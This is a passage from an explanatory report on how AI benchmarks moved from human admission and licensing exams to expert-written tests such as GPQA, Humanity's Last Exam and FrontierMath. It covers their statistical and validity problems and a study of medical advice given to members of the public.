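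The mathematics contest results were even stranger. Haiku, the smallest model, scored 54 out of 150 on the AMC 10, while Sonnet scored 24, below the 30 or so expected from guessing. On the AMC 8, for younger pupils, Sonnet led by 54 to 36. Anthropic had noticed how much these results varied and asked each question five times. It also used the 2023 contests, while GPT-4's scores came from the 2022 contests. The scores weren't necessarily wrong, but it is hard to see how they could have helped a customer choose between Haiku and Sonnet.

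Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) no longer included human exam scores. It reports eight standard text benchmarks, five vision benchmarks and a new internal test in which the model had to fix bugs or add features in real software projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of those problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38 percent. For law, the addendum reports specialists' preferences instead of exam scores. Anthropic asked specialists to compare the two models' answers, and in law they preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82 percent of the time.

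There is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the exams because Opus had been outscored on some of them. The addendum also omits seven of the fifteen standard benchmarks from the Claude 3 table, including several on which Opus had scored higher than GPT-4, so the company was evidently shortening the list in general. It also published results that were lower than a competitor's, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 71.1 percent on the MATH benchmark against 76.6 for GPT-4o. When Meta gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of human exams the following month, the model did about as well as GPT-4o.

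### Llama 3.1 and the crowd at the top

Meta released its Llama 3.1 models for anyone to download in July 2024. The accompanying report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), contains the most careful exam table of this period. The table is easy to miss because it is on page 36, and neither the abstract nor the main results table on page 3 mentions exams.

Meta avoided the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison by running the exams on its rivals' models as well as its own. It used four official LSATs, eight SATs from a study guide, two GRE practice tests, one official GMAT (the business school admission exam) and one practice exam for each AP subject. It left out every question with an image. For most exams it reported the share of correct answers, with a 95 percent margin of error, and it gave scaled scores only for the GRE's two main sections. The selection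 below compares the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with its strongest competitors and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Exam | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 81.1% ± 3.8 | 77.4% ± 4.1 | 80.0% ± 3.9 | 54.3% ± 4.9 |
| SAT Reading | 74.8% ± 3.7 | 82.1% ± 3.3 | 85.1% ± 3.1 | 61.3% ± 4.2 |
| SAT Math | 94.9% ± 2.3 | 95.5% ± 2.2 | 95.8% ± 2.1 | 77.3% ± 4.4 |
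| GMAT Quantitative | 96.0% ± 7.7 | 92.0% ± 10.6 | 92.0% ± 10.6 | 36.0% ± 18.8 |
| AP Biology | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 91.7% ± 11.1 |
| AP average | 93.5% ± 1.9 | 93.0% ± 2.0 | 92.2% ± 2.1 | 70.2% ± 3.5 |
| GRE Quantitative | 162 | 166 | 164 | 155 |
| GRE Verbal | 166 | 167 | 167 | 154 |

The exams still separated strong models from weak ones. On the AP average, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than 20 points behind the three leading models. But those three were within 1.3 points of each other, and Grattafiori and colleagues called the models' performance "very similar". Such a result is of little use to a company that wants to show its new model is the best.

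To calculate the margins, Meta treated the questions on an exam as a sample from a much larger pool of possible ones:

margin = 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / N)

Here S is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. The LSAT margin of error of 3.8 points implies about 400 questions, or four tests of roughly 100. Llama's 3.7-point lead over GPT-4o is therefore about 15 questions, and the two ranges overlap heavily. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question might have shown a real difference, but these margins do not establish one.

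Many of the other exams were much shorter. The margins imply that the GMAT's quantitative part had 25 questions, so Llama's lead there, 96 percent to 92, amounted to one question. AP Biology had about 24 questions left after Meta removed those with images.

The formula also fails for AP Biology. At 100 percent, S × (1 − S) is zero, so the margin is zero, which implies that the model could never make a mistake. But a model that gets 88 percent of such questions right would have about a one in twenty chance of answering 24 in a row correctly. Grattafiori and colleagues acknowledged that the formula is not strictly valid for scores with a maximum, and that the real uncertainty is larger than the margins show. Four of the seven models in the full table had perfect scores in biology and five had them in psychology, so readers could not tell from those rows which of these models was better.

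SAT Reading was an exception, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama by more than ten points, well outside the margins of error. At least one ordinary school exam could therefore still distinguish between leading models in the summer of 2024. Meta did not comment on the result.

Meta reported the share of correct answers, which also changed what some of the exams measured. In 2023 GPT-4 had received a 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature, partly because of weak essays. In Meta's table GPT-4o gets 88.9 percent on an exam of the same name, but the margin of error implies about 54 questions marked right or wrong, with no essays marked on a scale. GPT-4o may well have been better at literature than GPT-4, but we can't tell from these two results.

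Other scores that look comparable have similar problems. GPT-3.5 has a GRE Quantitative score of 147 in OpenAI's table, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has 155 in Meta's. The difference could come from a newer version of the model, different practice tests, or the removal of questions with images. On GRE Verbal, GPT-4o scored 167 in Meta's table, two points lower than OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 more than a year earlier. The lower score probably doesn't mean that OpenAI's models had become worse at reading.

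To check for leaked questions, Meta also searched its training text for overlapping sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words). It flagged 98 percent of AGIEval, a benchmark made from exams such as the SAT, the LSAT and the gaokao, and estimated that this overlap had raised the largest model's score by 16.3 points. The estimate is shaky because it relies on a comparison with the unflagged 2 percent, which may simply have been harder. Still, the results suggest that text from well-known exams had become very difficult to keep out of training data, and the report's exam table includes no comparable check.

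### From the 40th percentile to a perfect score

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model". It wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI had trained it by rewarding good ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opens with results in programming contests, competition mathematics and specialist science questions. It also reports testing o1 on "a diverse set of human exams", but those results appear only in a chart and not in the appendix's table of exact figures.

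GPT-4's Codeforces programming rating of 392 had been one of its weakest scores. OpenAI reported a rating of 1,673 for o1, at the 89th percentile of human competitors, and put the result in the first sentence of the announcement. Launch documents still compared models with people, but developers now preferred comparisons with the winners of difficult contests to comparisons with ordinary law school candidates.

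Others still found the old exams useful. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbies for AI safety laws, began *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* with the LSAT. It put GPT-3.5 around the 40th percentile, GPT-4 around the 88th, and o1 probably at the 98th or 99th. The group estimated o1's percentile from past LSAT results because OpenAI had published only the share of correct answers. The three numbers come from different tests and methods, but the rise is far larger than any plausible error. LSAT percentiles were probably still the quickest way to explain the models' improvement to readers in Congress.

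It was also nearly the last time anyone could describe progress that way, because a model at the 99th percentile has no room to improve on that scale. Within two years the score itself had reached its limit. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documented the first language model to answer every question on an officially released LSAT correctly.

Ku tested eight reasoning models. Changing the prompt, shuffling the answer options and sampling several responses made no meaningful difference to their scores, but removing the reasoning phase lowered the best models' accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on the logical reasoning questions. This fits the large gain that o1 had made on the LSAT. A model with a perfect score would therefore still get at least about 92 percent without that phase, well above the 81.1 percent of the best model in Meta's table.

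Smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones wrote equally complete chains of steps but scored far lower on the LSAT, which was not yet saturated for them. An exam that no longer separates the leading models can therefore still be a good test of smaller ones.

### The reasons developers gave and the ones they didn't

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained why human exams had lost their place in model announcements. OpenAI came closest in the o1 announcement, where it said that leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that these benchmarks no longer distinguished between them. Both are mathematics benchmarks made for testing AI. OpenAI did not extend the point to the LSAT or AP exams, although a reader can clearly infer that it applies to an AP exam on which four models have a perfect score.

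Developers said more about what they liked in other tests. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic singled out GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as "of particular interest" because it was new and difficult. Opus got about half of the questions right. xAI had chosen its Hungarian exam because the questions were too recent to be in the training data. Both companies evidently wanted questions that models had not seen, and old LSATs and bar exams were a poor source of those.

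Saturation is the usual explanation for the end of the exam table, and it fits the AP exams, but it does not explain the timing very well. GPT-3.5 already had the top mark of 5 in three AP subjects in March 2023, and GPT-4's 169 on GRE Verbal was one point below the maximum. But Anthropic's models still had plenty of room to improve when the company dropped its exam table in June 2024. Its best published LSAT score was 161 on a scale that goes up to 180, and Opus had earned less than half the points on the AMC 10 and AMC 12.

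Noise and inconsistent methods probably mattered more for the LSAT and the GRE. Developers used different practice tests, prompts and rules for images, which often changed scores by as much as the gaps between rival models. Standard benchmarks had some of the same problems, since companies varied the number of worked examples, but every model answered the same questions.

Slow marking is another likely reason. Expert grading had already limited OpenAI to one attempt at each of GPT-4's written questions. A developer that tests dozens of versions of a model before a launch can't wait for graders each time, while a computer can mark a multiple-choice benchmark or run a piece of code in minutes. Anthropic reported a GRE Writing score for Opus but not for Sonnet or Haiku, and the section on exams doesn't say who marked the essays.

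Copyright must also have been a nuisance. The organizations that write exams sell their practice papers, and OpenAI and the bar exam researchers had to buy theirs. A developer can quote a score from such a paper but may not be free to publish the questions. Anyone can download MMLU or HumanEval, but outsiders who want to check an exam score have to buy the same paper and guess at the rest of the procedure.

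Finally, the readers of launch documents had changed. In March 2023, OpenAI had to show how much a new model had improved to a public that had only just discovered ChatGPT. By mid-2024, many readers were programmers and businesses choosing between several capable models, and they could judge what they would be paying for better from a test on real software bugs than from an LSAT score.

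## Questions written by experts take the place of exams

GPQA, the science benchmark that Anthropic singled out in the Claude 3 model card, appeared in November 2023, while other developers were still copying OpenAI's exam table. It is an expert-written benchmark, meaning specialists wrote its questions to test AI, not people. Such a benchmark avoids most of the practical problems that made admission and licensing exams awkward for developers. But no year group of students has ever taken it, so readers have no familiar scale for judging a score.

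### GPQA and the people who could not answer it

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". David Rein of New York University and colleagues built it to study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, so they needed questions whose answers an intelligent outsider could not easily check. They hired people who had or were working toward a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry to write difficult multiple-choice questions in their own fields, each with four options and an explanation of the answer.

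Another specialist in the same field then tried each question and suggested improvements. The writer revised it, and a different specialist answered the new version. Finally, three people with similar training in a different field tried it, using any website but no AI assistant. Writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and when outsiders did not, so they gained nothing by making a question hard with confusing wording.

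The non-specialists spent more than half an hour on each question on average but got only 34 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Specialists got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they recognized afterward. GPT-4 scored 39 percent at the time, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which summarizes the design.

Most launch documents use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the 448 questions. A question qualified if both specialists got it right and most of the outsiders got it wrong. Because people's answers determined the selection, the human scores for the full set do not apply to Diamond, where specialists should do better and outsiders worse. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models independently, still gives the full set's 65 and 34 percent as the scores for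 Diamond.

The benchmark catalog LabIndex lists a score of 81.3 percent for specialists on GPQA Diamond. The score would be 100 percent if both specialists had answered every question correctly the first time, so the rule for selecting questions evidently allowed some that a specialist got wrong but then acknowledged as a mistake. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it reported a score of 69.7 percent from PhD holders it had recruited itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes OpenAI's figure to the original paper, apparently by mistake.

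GPQA has at least four human baselines (scores by a described group of people on the same benchmark): 65, 69.7, 74 and 81.3 percent. o1 scored 77.3 percent, higher than all but the last, so whether it outscored people depends on the baseline used. OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass PhD-level experts on the benchmark, but added that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

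The models' own scores were also unstable. Anthropic found that Claude 3 Opus's results on Diamond varied so much between runs that it reported the average of ten runs, with the answer options shuffled each time. When the UK AI Security Institute ran Diamond in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 65.2 percent. But Gemini's run took 70 minutes and GPT-5.1's took about two minutes, so much of the gap probably reflects how long each model reasoned before answering.

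GPQA questions seem to require both specialist knowledge and reasoning. An opinion piece on the site From the New World objected to Anthropic's listing of the benchmark under "reasoning", arguing that it must measure narrow expertise because its designers had kept questions that clever generalists could not solve. The objection is partly right, but scores rose sharply once OpenAI trained a model, o1, to reason at length. GPT-4o, released four months before o1, got 50.6 percent in OpenAI's tests, and it is unlikely that greater knowledge of chemistry alone explains o1's higher score.

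### Humanity's Last Exam and the rule against solvable questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) began with a public appeal, Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024). Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, issued it in September with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. The launch of OpenAI's o1 was part of the reason. The center wrote in its version of the appeal that o1 had come near the ceiling on the most popular benchmarks a week earlier. One of those benchmarks was MMLU, which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create four years before.

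Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Every answer had to be short and checkable, and contributors could not take questions from textbooks or the web.

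The experts also had to write questions that current models got wrong. The submission site for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only questions on two further versions of o1. If the answer was a word or number, all the models had to fail. On multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to answer correctly, since it might have guessed.

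The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these questions for clarity and difficulty and suggested changes. The organizers and a smaller group of trained reviewers then made the final choice. The public set has 2,500 questions, 41 percent of them in mathematics. The organizers keep another set private to detect models that have learned the public answers.

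The review process was weakest at checking answers. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, which must have exempted many questions meant to need graduate training. The organizers later paid the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which decay within milliseconds, and the element may well be neither a gas nor chemically inert.

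Phan and colleagues responded with their own review and found that experts disputed about 18 percent of answers in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25 percent if one reviewer's dissent was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They argued that one reviewer can easily miss a decisive old paper, and that some answers come from a contributor's own unpublished experiments. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the whole public set.

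Their point about single reviewers is fair, but an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for marking anyone. Even a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent is high for an exam, since experts would dispute about 385 of the 2,500 answers.

The rule that models must fail probably made this problem worse. If a contributor supplies a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had wrong answers, and that nearly all of them passed for this reason. They would make up about 27 percent of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The real share is unknown, and some attempts were revised versions of the same question, but a modest error rate among submissions could easily become a large one after the filter.

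### What a GPQA percentage leaves out

GPT-4 scored 163 on GRE Quantitative, which put it at about the 80th percentile of test takers. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, or about 100 of the 198 questions, but that score has no percentile because there is no large group of candidates to compare it with. The score shows only that Opus did better than the outsiders Rein and colleagues hired and worse than the specialists. Even this comparison is uneven, because each specialist answered questions in one field and Opus answered them in all three.

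The HLE paper reports no human score, even from small groups like these. The benchmark's questions cover more than a hundred subjects, so no one person could be an expert in most of them.

The GRE also illustrates what happens when test designers filter out questions that a model can answer. GPT-3.5 scored 147 on the quantitative section, which corresponds to 17 right answers out of 40. If the examiners had deleted those 17 questions, GPT-3.5 would have scored 0 out of 23. Its mathematical ability would have been the same, and it had beaten about a quarter of human candidates on the full exam. If GPT-4 had also answered those 17 correctly, its score would have fallen from 33 out of 40 (82.5 percent) to 16 out of 23 (70 percent).

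On the full section, the older model scored 42.5 percent and the newer one 82.5 percent. On the filtered section, they scored 0 and 70 percent. Filtering therefore makes the older model look incapable and the newer model's progress look faster than it was.

The first HLE scores were 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 4.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0 percent for o1. They were low because the organizers had used all four models to filter out questions, rejecting those the models answered correctly. The scores were above zero only because models do not answer the same way every time. A model that solves a problem on one try in five will usually miss it during filtering and may then get it right on the test. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

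"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) describes its results as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts, but the filter guaranteed low scores for these models whether the gap was large or small. Tung Nguyen, a contributor at Texas A&M University, went further in a university news item (Texas A&M, 2026), calling HLE one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence and saying that the gap "remains wide". A low score shows that a model can't answer some questions that someone can, but measuring the gap would also require knowing how people do on questions they did not write.

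The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), makes somewhat more modest claims. It drops "Humanity's Last Exam" from the title and describes HLE as an expert-level benchmark, no longer as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 70 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. A contributor recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number of around 20 digits or more, so a model could hardly guess it and a computer could check it without reading a proof. Epoch AI later allowed other kinds of exact answer. At first, the best models solved about 2 percent of the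 problems.

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored 25 percent on FrontierMath. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that many of the mathematicians had not known about this involvement, and that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

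Epoch AI said in a reply under the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. The agreement was verbal. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke it, but unpublished problems are valuable because outsiders don't have to take a developer's word that it didn't train on them.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better setup, and it used a different selection of problems, so its higher score does not show that it cheated.

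FrontierMath also had more errors than Epoch AI had estimated. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and used 10 percent as a cautious estimate. In 2026 it checked the whole set with the help of AI. The corrected version, dated June 12 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which means 42 percent of the original 350 had contained errors.

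Scores from before that date are therefore hard to interpret. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system of the same name, a group of cooperating AI agents, solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them. But 19 of the 50 problems then in Tier 4 later needed correction or removal, so even a solver who got every answer right might have scored only about 62 percent.

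### Mathematics competitions, the last human exams

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) stayed near the top of launch documents after other kinds of human exam had gone. It is for high-school students who do well on the AMC 10 or AMC 12, contests on which GPT-4 had done badly. Each of its 15 problems has a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it quickly and guessing is nearly useless. The organizers also write new problems every year. The AIME therefore had most of the advantages of an expert-written benchmark, and thousands of students took it as well.

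OpenAI featured the 2024 AIME in its o1 announcement. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. O1's score rose to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93 percent when it used another program to choose from 1,000. OpenAI wrote that this last result would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country. Those students got one attempt, so the fair comparison is with o1's 74 percent, or about 11 of the 15 problems.

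The AIME has two versions a year, so a model faces 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 96.7 percent for o3. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent on that year's exams without outside tools, and in December GPT-5.2 got every problem right. By then, leading models differed by at most two problems.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is much harder. The best high-school mathematicians from each country have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems with full proofs, each worth seven points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

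In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About 11 percent of the 630 human contestants won gold. Both companies said their models had read the problems in ordinary language and written their proofs within the contest's time limit. Each model solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

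The IMO's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the standards they used for students, while OpenAI hired three former IMO medalists, who marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) praises the contest as an early case of official judges marking AI work, which is true only of Google's entry. OpenAI published its proofs, and mathematicians who read them generally accepted them, so the difference in graders probably did not affect the score.

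The IMO's president said that the organizers could confirm that the proofs they had seen were correct, but not how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on IMO questions. Students prepare with similar material, but they can't bring notes into the exam.

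The medals were also limited as launch evidence because customers could not use either model. In August, Google released a faster version of its system and, based on its own marking, put it at bronze level on the same problems. Google was unusually frank in showing how far the product fell short of the result it had publicized.

### How long the new tests lasted

The table gives the first scores on each test, the human scores that exist, and the highest scores by late 2026.

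| Test | Early score | Human baseline | When a model passed it | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (November 2023) | 35.7% (GPT-4) | 65% to 81.3% | September 2024 (o1) for the lowest, December 2024 (o3) for the highest | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AIME | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024 exams) | About 93% for the top 500 students, by OpenAI's estimate | December 2024 (o3), without picking from 1,000 answers | 100% (GPT-5.2, 2025 exams) |
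| FrontierMath (November 2024) | About 2% | 19% (teams of mathematicians) | Spring 2025 (o4-mini) | 98% on Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | 8.0% (o1) | None | Not applicable | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

The FrontierMath baseline comes from a contest that Epoch AI held in 2025. Eight teams of mathematicians had four and a half hours for 23 problems, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, did slightly better than the average team. The teams would surely have solved more with several days, so the baseline is low. But on GPQA, o3 scored 87.7 percent, above even the specialists' 81.3, only 13 months after the benchmark came out.

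Epoch AI repeated some of the developers' GPQA tests, and its results supported their figures. It got 84.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the 86.4 percent that Google had reported.

By 2026 GPQA had stopped being useful for comparing the best models. Vals AI, another independent tester, states on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the test on new releases because it has saturated. The top three models on the page were within a percentage point of one another, or less than two questions. LabIndex quotes an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8 percent of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid, yet GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven. Either the estimate is too high or the best models sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty question, perhaps because they have seen it before.

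Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster at the end. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98 percent on Tier 4, where the best result in May had been 48 percent. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had already reached about 90 percent on FrontierMath by the summer. OpenAI had access to some of the problems and Anthropic did not, so that access seems unlikely to explain the jump. The corrected answers must also account for part of the increase.

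HLE has lasted longest. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, scored 25.3 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5 percent, which means the model still misses about 1,100 of the 2,500 questions. Nobody knows how many of those misses are the model's mistakes, because experts would dispute several hundred of the official answers.

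## Did exam scores predict professional work?

Even if every score in OpenAI's exam table was accurate and GPT-4 could answer most bar exam questions, a law firm would still want to know how well it could do legal work. The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that exams designed for people can't measure this because they lack construct validity when a language model takes them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures.

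Narayanan and Kapoor reported Bender's point on AI Snake Oil and supplied much of the reasoning for it. They argued, in part, that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, which resemble one another more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Professional exams also give too much weight to subject knowledge, because practical skills are much harder to test in a standardized way. This is also true when people take the exams, but it matters more for language models because knowledge is their greatest strength.

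Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that GPT-4 might pass an exam with much shallower reasoning than a law graduate needs. A graduate has seen a limited number of practice questions, so they have to reason through new ones, and they will use the same reasoning at work. GPT-4 had read so much text that even a new question probably resembled something in its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor expected shallow reasoning to fail where a model had little to draw on, as with the legal consequences of a new technology.

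Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores correlate with performance on the task of interest. It is easier to check than construct validity because it doesn't require defining an ability such as "legal ability" first. Narayanan and Kapoor asked for this kind of evidence, though they did not use the term, and preferred studies of professionals using AI tools in their jobs. Researchers in medicine and law have since run several such studies.

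### When equal scores mean equal ability

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about candidates into a condition that researchers can test. It compares giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

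The condition is measurement invariance, the property that equal ability yields the same distribution of test scores in two groups. Psychologists use it to check, for example, whether a test is biased against non-native speakers. In symbols:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score on a question, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability behind it, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The left side describes the scores of members of group g at a given level of ability, and the right side describes the scores of everyone at that level. If the two are equal, a person's group doesn't help predict their score once we know their ability.

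Measurement invariance requires that language models and people with the same skill be equally likely to answer a question correctly. For example, a bar exam question might ask about a neighbor who has used a strip of someone else's land for years and now claims to own it. If law graduates with a certain skill at handling property disputes get it right 70 percent of the time, models with the same skill should too. But a model that has read thousands of explanations of the rule might get it right 90 percent of the time and still be no better than those graduates at a real dispute, where someone has to find out when the fence went up and whether the owner objected. The question would then be easier for models than for equally skilled people, and a model's percentile among human candidates would be too high.

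To look for such differences, Sühr and colleagues start from a simple equation for each question:

score = α + λξ + ε

Here α reflects how easy the question is, λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and ε is random error. Researchers can estimate α and λ separately for people and for models. If only λ is the same for both, a weaker property called metric invariance holds. A given gain in score would then reflect the same gain in ability for a model as for a person, although their scores would still not be directly comparable. In that case, GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5 in the exam table could be meaningful even if its rank among law graduates was not.

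Sühr and colleagues use a personality test as their worked example, not a licensing exam, so they show that the comparison with human candidates lacks support, but not that it is wrong. Checking the bar exam the same way would be hard because it would require a representative sample of models. One public ranking lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of the same few.

They also argue that testing models on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and they point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake, AI-generated cases. But they offer no evidence that an exam score influenced those lawyers.

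### The same problem in other benchmarks

Dropping human exams does not solve the problem of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

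The review found that 38.2 percent of the benchmarks took material from human exams or other existing sources. One of its examples is the AIME mathematics contest. Students take it without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers.

One problem is that researchers measure what is easy to measure. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter points out that very few people use language models for the mathematics problems and hard science questions that fill the standard benchmarks. Reiter, who works on AI for patients, has repeatedly seen models write things that upset patients, but failed to get support for a benchmark that measures this.

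### Medical knowledge and the people who need it

Medicine is a good field for comparing exam scores with performance in use, because models' exam scores are now nearly perfect. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.84 percent, 4.8 points more than GPT-4o, on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams.

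*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) tested whether members of the public could use such knowledge. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

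Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, no better than the control group.

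The transcripts suggest that users left out information the models needed and then had trouble using the answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, probably because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not very good at picking the right ones. Two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

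Part of the gap between the models alone and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models alone averaged 56.3 percent at choosing a response, much lower than their score for identifying conditions.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether models' exam scores predicted their users' results. They chose 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' score on the matching scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent. Some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had six), so chance may have hidden a weak relationship, but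 a strong one would probably have shown up.

Testing with a language model that plays the patient is far cheaper than testing with real participants, but it did not work well either. The simulated patients did better than the participants and gave much more uniform answers, so their results were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult.

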